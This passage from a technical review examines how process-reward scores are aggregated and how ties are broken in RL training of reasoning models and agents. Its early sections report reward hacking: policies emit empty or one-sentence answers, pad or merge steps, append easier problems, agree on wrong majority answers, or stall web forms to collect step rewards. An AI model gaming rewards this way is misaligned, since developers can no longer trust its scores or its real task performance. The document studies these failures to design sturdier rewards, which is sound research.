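Cheng, Qiao and colleagues report an average of 49.3 for process rewards alone on the second model, but the five scores they list average 48.3, the same as for verifiable rewards. Most of that model's gain from mixing the two rewards comes from AMC 2023, where its score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, or nine more problems out of 40. The other two models also improved with mixing, but by less.

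Using the minimum delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. With process rewards alone, the policy eventually began to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you", at step 270 in the main run. The PRM's score for a step does not depend on whether more steps follow, so it gave these answers high rewards. Mixing in the verifiable rewards prevented this, because an empty answer is never correct. But when the researchers doubled the process rewards in a mixed run, training collapsed within five updates after the policy began to give long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted.

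Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found similar failures when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems with PRM scores as the only reward. When the reward was the minimum of a Qwen PRM's step scores, the model learned to write one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so the reward reached 1.0, but accuracy fell to zero.

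When the reward was the last score from a Skywork PRM, the model instead wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. Rephrasing the model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics lowered their average reward from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained model scored 0.25, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The two runs used different PRMs and different rules, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the rule. The problems were also very hard for a model of this size, so it had little chance of raising the reward by solving them.

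### Which rules reward adding, merging or omitting steps?

Suppose a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, and the scores of unchanged steps stay the same.

| Change | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Add an easy first step at 0.95 | 3.35 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Merge the first two steps into one at 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
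| Omit the middle step | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An agent can raise the sum or mean by padding the trajectory, the product by merging steps, and the mean, product or minimum by leaving out the weakest step. None of these changes affects the last score, but the agent can raise it by making the ending look convincing. If scores can be negative, stopping early can also raise the sum. In practice, omitting a step may lower the scores of later ones, as the deletion tests in *StrictPRMBench* showed.

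*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports both padding and merging during training. One of its rewards gave 60% of the weight to a verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the share of steps marked correct. The policy learned to split simple operations into many steps, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270. If one of five steps is wrong, the share of correct steps is 0.80, but splitting the four correct steps into 19 raises it to 0.95.

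Another reward divided each step's mark by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Suppose one correct solution has a single step, which earns 1, and another has ten steps, which earn 0.1 each. The average over all eleven steps is 0.18. Subtracting that average from each step's reward and summing over the remaining steps gives the short solution 0.82 and the first step of the long one −0.82, the total of ten deficits of about 0.08. Training would discourage the longer solution even though every step is correct.

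The policy also learned to append an unrelated problem it could already solve, and the reward model graded that problem instead of the real one. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, prevented this.

Agents that use tools show the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes web agents that get a reward for each step and keep filling in fields without submitting the form. Giving step rewards only when the task succeeds removes this incentive, but then an untrained agent that always fails gets no reward to learn from. The proposed compromise keeps rewards for safety, correct structure and verified progress, and gives secondary rewards, such as those for efficiency, only when the task succeeds.

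*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar failure in video editing. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result, so the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight on process rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 limited the problem. The average score on the first three task types was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone, so process rewards added little to final performance on those tasks, although they encouraged longer reasoning and more frequent reflection.

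*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) discourages padding with penalties. An agent could run the same test again and again to satisfy a judge that checks for repeated attempts at a fix. The method therefore scores each tool call 0 or −1, with −1 for patterns such as consecutive repetition. Extra calls cannot increase this part of the reward, though on its own it would favour an agent that does nothing.

Reward models that write critiques can also learn to pad them. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a reward for covering the points in human critiques led the model to write far too many critiques. A measure that also counted unmatched points against the model worked better at first, but the model later began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

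Diffusion models usually have a fixed number of denoising steps, so they cannot raise their reward by adding steps. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that they can still learn shortcuts, such as repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns, when every step receives the same final reward. Scoring each step separately would not remove these shortcuts if the image scorer gives those patterns high scores.

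### Do strategyproof rules stop padding?

A model that writes an extra step usually creates another evaluation point, whereas a candidate in an election cannot create voters. Strategyproof rules do not protect against this. In the running example, the three trivial steps that raised candidate C's mean would also raise its median, from 0.70 to 0.93. The median resists one exaggerated score, but a model can control it by writing enough easy steps.

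Drawing one step at random and using its score as the reward has a similar weakness, because the expected reward is the mean of all the step scores. Padding the trajectory therefore raises the expected reward exactly as much as it would if the reward were the mean, even though no evaluator could gain by lying about which candidate it prefers.

A policy can also manipulate a vote among its own solutions, because it produces both the candidate answers and the votes. Rahman and colleagues rewarded solutions that matched the most common answer among 16. After 150 training steps, performance collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A majority vote is useful evidence only if the solutions don't depend on it, and they do once training rewards them for agreeing.

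The more reliable protections work outside the aggregation rule. They include checking the final answer, requiring a fixed format, and using potential-based rewards, which cancel out when the agent loops back to an earlier state. Each has gaps; for example, a checker can accept bad answers, as happened in PURE.

### Do judges prefer longer trajectories?

An agent can also benefit from padding its trajectory when there are no step scores, if the judge of the whole trajectory favours length. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a test in which a program adds redundant, repeated steps to a good trajectory and the judge compares the result with the original. The *trajectory-length bias* is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the padded version.

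KC reports results only for ordinary text padded with repeated sentences. A 7-billion-parameter judge preferred the padded text in 3 of 40 judgments in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). These results show that the bias can occur, but they are too few to compare the languages reliably and give no estimate for agent trajectories.

PRMs may be less sensitive to wordiness. Tiwari and colleagues found that making steps more or less wordy lowered the scores of two PRMs by an average of only 0.01 to 0.04.

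### Can the choice of evaluation points decide the winner?

A developer can change the result without altering any scores by choosing where to evaluate the trajectory. These are the mean scores from the running example under different choices of evaluation points.

| Evaluation points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, middle and late | **0.75** | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Middle and late | 0.65 | 0.75 | **0.80** |
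| Early, middle twice, and late | 0.69 | **0.78** | 0.68 |

Any of the three candidates can win, and the developer can influence which one does without intending to. For example, a developer who scores every tenth denoising step but adds extra checks in the middle, where the scorer works well, gives the middle steps more weight.

Using only rankings does not help. The Borda count gives a three-way tie in the running example, but B wins if the middle point counts twice. Duplicates do not affect the minimum, since repeating a score cannot change the lowest one, but dropping the early point changes its winner from B to C.

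In 1992, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick began the formal study of this kind of interference, which they called *control*. They asked how hard it is for the chair of an election to work out which voters or candidates to add or remove. For some rules the problem is computationally hard, which might protect a large election. But 20 possible evaluation points on a trajectory have only about a million subsets, so a program can try them all.

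Ranked pairs and maximal lotteries both resist near-duplicate candidates, but they do not protect against copied evaluation points. Each copy is another vote, and these rules count it like any other.

Developers can limit this manipulation by choosing the evaluation points before seeing the candidates, much as elections fix the electoral roll before anyone votes, and by giving each stage a fixed share of the total weight. Two middle scores would then split the middle's share, so duplicating a score would have no effect. For reasoning models, the stages must not depend on how the model divides its text, or the model could still change the weights. Developers can also drop each evaluation point in turn and check whether the winner changes. In the running example, A still wins only if the middle point is dropped, so its victory depends heavily on which points the developer chose.

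## How should ties be settled?

In the running example, A, B and C each come first, second and third once, so a rule that treats all points alike (anonymity) and all candidates alike (neutrality) must produce a three-way tie. A program that must return one trajectory therefore has to use other information or favour a point or a candidate.

### Which ties are unavoidable?

With two candidates, the difficulty arises only when the votes divide equally. May's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, assumes that each point votes for one of the two. The rule must accept every combination of votes and be anonymous, neutral and *positively responsive*. The last condition means that a winning or tied candidate wins if it gains votes. Only majority rule, with a tie when the votes are equal, meets these conditions. By anonymity, only the number of votes for each candidate matters.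 If the numbers are equal, reversing every vote leaves them unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. By positive responsiveness, switching one vote then decides the result. With an odd number of points, suppose a candidate one vote ahead did not win. By neutrality, it would not lose when one vote behind. Switching one vote to it would put it one ahead and make it win, which contradicts the assumption.

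For more candidates, the answer depends on the numbers of candidates and points. Let n points each rank m candidates without ties. Hervé Moulin proved that an anonymous and neutral rule with a single winner exists if and only if m cannot be written as a sum of one or more divisors of n, where each divisor is greater than 1 and may be repeated. Such a rule exists for three candidates and seven points, but not for three candidates and three points, because 3 divides 3.

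Five candidates and six points fail because 5 = 2 + 3, and both 2 and 3 divide 6. We can split the candidates into a pair and a trio, start from any ranking, and produce five more by repeatedly swapping the pair and rotating the trio. A sixth step would return to the first ranking, so renaming the candidates this way in all six rankings leaves the set of rankings unchanged but moves every candidate. Whichever candidate a rule picks, neutrality therefore requires it to pick a different one. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) gives a proof of the full theorem.

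Even when the numbers of candidates and points pass the test, a fair rule may have to pick a candidate that every point ranks last. Four candidates and three points pass, but suppose the points rank A, B and C in a cycle and all put D last. A fair rule has no basis for choosing among A, B and C, so it must pick D. *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited* (Ozkes and Sanver, 2020) reports Moulin's stricter condition for rules that never pick a candidate when every point prefers the same rival: n must have no prime divisor less than or equal to m. With more than one evaluation point, a batch of 16 candidates therefore needs at least 17 points, and a batch of 64 needs at least 67.

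Many ties are still avoidable. Ozkes and Sanver describe a rule that counts first places, keeps only the candidates with the most, and recounts among them until nothing changes. If k candidates remain, they share the n first places equally, so k must divide n. Copeland's rule gave a three-way tie in the earlier seven-point profile, where A has three first places and B and C have two each. A developer can use this rule to break that tie in A's favour without treating any point or candidate specially. Xia (2022) proves in *Most Equitable Voting Rules* that every anonymous and neutral rule that allows ties has a tie-breaking method that preserves both properties on every profile where any method could.

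Extra data can help break a tie only if they distinguish the tied candidates. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, considers renamings of the candidates that leave both the standings and the extra data unchanged. If such a renaming turns one tied candidate into another, no rule that treats candidates alike can separate them. The developer must then keep the tie or add something arbitrary, such as a coin toss.

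### Where ties come from

Coarse scores cause ties more often than perfect symmetry does. If a checker gives each of 16 solutions a pass or a fail and the solver is right 60% of the time, about ten solutions will tie for first. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to questions about cause and effect with six pass-or-fail checks. That allows only seven scores, so at least two answers in a batch of eight must have the same score. Medians of grades from 1 to 5 also tie easily. Minimums tie when two solutions share their weakest step, or when a PRM gives every step the highest score.

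Ties in GRPO waste training data. If every candidate in a group has the same reward, subtracting the mean leaves zero and the standard deviation is also zero, so the advantage is undefined. As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, standard implementations set it to zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives how the update shrinks as more of a group's candidates get the same reward. If k of G candidates are correct, the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight, this factor is 0.50 with four correct answers, 0.33 with one and 0 with none.

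If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all G candidates in a group are correct or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For G = 8, this is under 1% at p = 0.5, 17% at p = 0.8 and 66% at p = 0.95. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore reserves full-strength GRPO updates for problems of intermediate difficulty.

A group can be unanimous because every response is bad. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that a group of uniformly unsafe responses produces no reward signal. In its experiments, GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts, so the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They suggest that the larger set provided more groups with mixed results, but they did not report how many were unanimous.

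One remedy is to discard unanimous groups and draw new prompts. *What Broke & Why* also suggests replacing the binary reward with a graded one. But GRPO can turn tiny differences into large advantages, as it does with SWE-TRACE's process scores, so a graded reward should break ties only if its small differences are meaningful.

### Does it matter if the first candidate wins?

Python's built-in `max` function returns the first of several equal values, so the order of the list settles any tie.

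Settling a tie by taking the first candidate in the list is harmless when the candidates are independent samples from one model, listed in the order they were sampled. Each tied candidate was equally likely to come first, so the choice is effectively random. The rule biases the choice if the order is related to quality or length. A program that lists solutions as parallel machines finish them will tend to favour short ones, and one that lists an agent's revisions in sequence will favour the oldest.

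*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) tests the second case while repeatedly revising the software around a language model. When several versions have the same score, the researchers keep the earliest, although the latest was made with more feedback. Small sets of test tasks produced many ties for the rival methods. Keeping the latest version instead did not change the methods' ranking.

Breaking ties alphabetically can affect conclusions about a whole benchmark. Gordienko and colleagues did this when they tested for single-peaked rankings on all 57 subjects, and 1,426 combinations of models and metrics passed. With reverse alphabetical order, 1,342 passed, but only 1,208 passed under both rules, so the result for 352 combinations depended on which rule was used.

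Random tie-breaking lowered the share of combinations that passed on every subject, but it hardly changed the share of individual subjects with single-peaked rankings, which was 69% with alphabetical tie-breaking and 70% with random. This is probably because alphabetical order breaks the same tie the same way on every subject, while random draws give each combination 57 separate chances to fail.

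If a model is asked to choose between tied candidates, their order may still affect its choice. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests models that choose among answers to questions about long videos. On one benchmark, the weakest model tended to choose based on an option's position in the list instead of the video.

### Looking further into the scores

Some rules produce ties only because they ignore most of the scores. Suppose X scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 at three points, and Y scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. A rule that compares only the minimums ties them at 0.5, although X is never worse than Y and is better at two points. *Leximin* compares the lowest scores first, then the second lowest, and so on. It picks X, whose second-lowest score is 0.9 to Y's 0.7. Like the minimum rule, leximin compares scores from different points, so it needs the same comparability between them.

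Leximin is harder to apply when trajectories differ in length. If one solution has scores of 0.5 and 0.9 and another has 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, they are equal until the shorter one has no scores left. Counting the missing score as 1 favours short solutions, and counting it as 0 favours long ones. Keeping the tie is safer, since the scores give no reason to prefer either solution.

*Majority judgment* refines the median in a similar way. It removes one median grade from each tied candidate and compares the medians of the remaining grades, taking the lower of the two middle grades when the number of grades is even. In the running example, B and C tie on a median of 0.70. Removing that grade leaves 0.60 and 0.90 for B, and 0.40 and 0.90 for C. B ranks higher because its lower grade is 0.60 and C's is 0.40. With three points, the method compares the medians first, then the minimums, then the maximums.

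Neither refinement breaks the tie if the candidates have the same scores in a different order. Suppose A scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 at the early, middle and late points, B scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, and C scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The mean, the product, leximin and majority judgment all give a three-way tie, because the candidates differ only in when they received each score.

Using evaluation times to break ties gives up anonymity, but this matters less than in an election because evaluation points, unlike voters, don't need to be treated equally. For forecasts of success, the last point is a reasonable tie-breaker, which makes C the winner.

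### A second criterion

When the main score is coarse, the tie-breaker can decide a large share of the results. *Co-PatcheR* (2025) generates 60 candidate repairs for each software problem and tests them, and several often pass the same tests. With the same candidates and tests, choosing among these tied candidates by majority vote was 46.0% accurate, compared with 45.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked them and 36.4% with a reward model for finished repairs. The comparison does not include random choice, which may have done better than the reward model.

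Applying finer criteria in sequence can leave almost no ties to settle arbitrarily. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) selects images from pairwise comparisons using Copeland's rule, then a tie-break, and picks the image in the lowest-numbered position only if both leave a tie. It never reached that last step in 384 groups of images.

Continuous scores rarely tie exactly, but a lead of 0.0001 from a noisy scorer is hardly better evidence than a coin toss. Treating small differences as ties means that ties are no longer transitive, so they cannot form part of a ranking. For example, if scores within 0.02 count as equal, then 0.800 ties with 0.785 and 0.785 ties with 0.770, but 0.800 beats 0.770.

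### Drawing lots or asking again

A lottery gives tied candidates equal chances regardless of their order, but the same batch can produce different results on different runs. To make the draw repeatable, a program can compute a pseudorandom number from each candidate's text and pick the candidate with the lowest number. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) builds 300 arbitrary rules this way for breaking ties between language models' answers, to check whether a proposed rule does better than an arbitrary one.

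An evaluator can score a tie by the probability that a random choice among the tied answers would be correct, instead of actually drawing one. If two of three tied answers are correct, the tie scores 0.67. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) scores tied votes this way, so its reported accuracy doesn't depend on the luck of a single draw.

Breaking ties at random is less suitable when the result is used as feedback. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) samples eight answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct, choosing at random if several are equally common. It then tells the language model whether each answer was right. If four answers are 12 and four are 15, chance decides which four the model is told are wrong.

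The alternative is to report no consensus or collect more votes, as *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) suggests. For trajectories, more votes could mean more completions from the tied candidates. More completions help if the tie comes from noise or a coarse scale, but not if one image has the better layout and the other the better texture.

### Learning from ties

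Training can use a tie without breaking it. DPO users commonly discard pairs of similar quality, and the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO has no outcome for a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bradley–Terry with two older models that allow ties. Here λ_A = e^r(A), where r(A) is A's reward, and λ_B is defined likewise.

The *Rao–Kupper model* assumes that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold, log ν:

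P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + ν·λ_B)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)·λ_A·λ_B / [(λ_A + ν·λ_B)(λ_B + ν·λ_A)]

The *Davidson model* makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning:

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν·√(λ_A·λ_B))

P(tie) = 2ν·√(λ_A·λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν·√(λ_A·λ_B))

Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the first model and to 1 in the second, so that equally good outputs tie half the time. The table gives the probabilities of a win for A, a tie, and a win for B.

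| Model | Equal rewards | λ_A four times λ_B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 50%, 0%, 50% | 80%, 0%, 20% |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 57%, 35%, 8% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 44%, 44%, 11% |

If Bradley–Terry gives a 4 to 1 ratio of A's wins to B's, the Davidson model keeps that ratio, whereas Rao–Kupper raises it to about 7 to 1. In DPO, the difference in reward between two outputs comes from how far training has raised the probability of each relative to the reference copy. Pairs with a clear winner increase this difference, and tied pairs move it towards zero.

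Chen and colleagues tested both versions on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better output marked as the winner, reduced performance. The new versions avoided this drop. They performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs and stayed closer to the reference model.

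Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs usually gave one of two nearly equal new translations a preference probability close to 1, rather than close to 0.5. When the researchers used the Rao–Kupper model to label each pair as a win or a tie, ordinary DPO identified 33% of ties and the version trained on ties identified 72%. But training on ties lowered accuracy on clear pairs from 87% to 75%. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a similar model of ties to train a reward model for video, so that the two videos in a tied pair get nearly equal rewards.

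A developer could label a pair of trajectories as tied when equal numbers of evaluation points favor each one. But a model trained on that label will not distinguish two attempts that are equally good throughout from two that are each much better at half the points.
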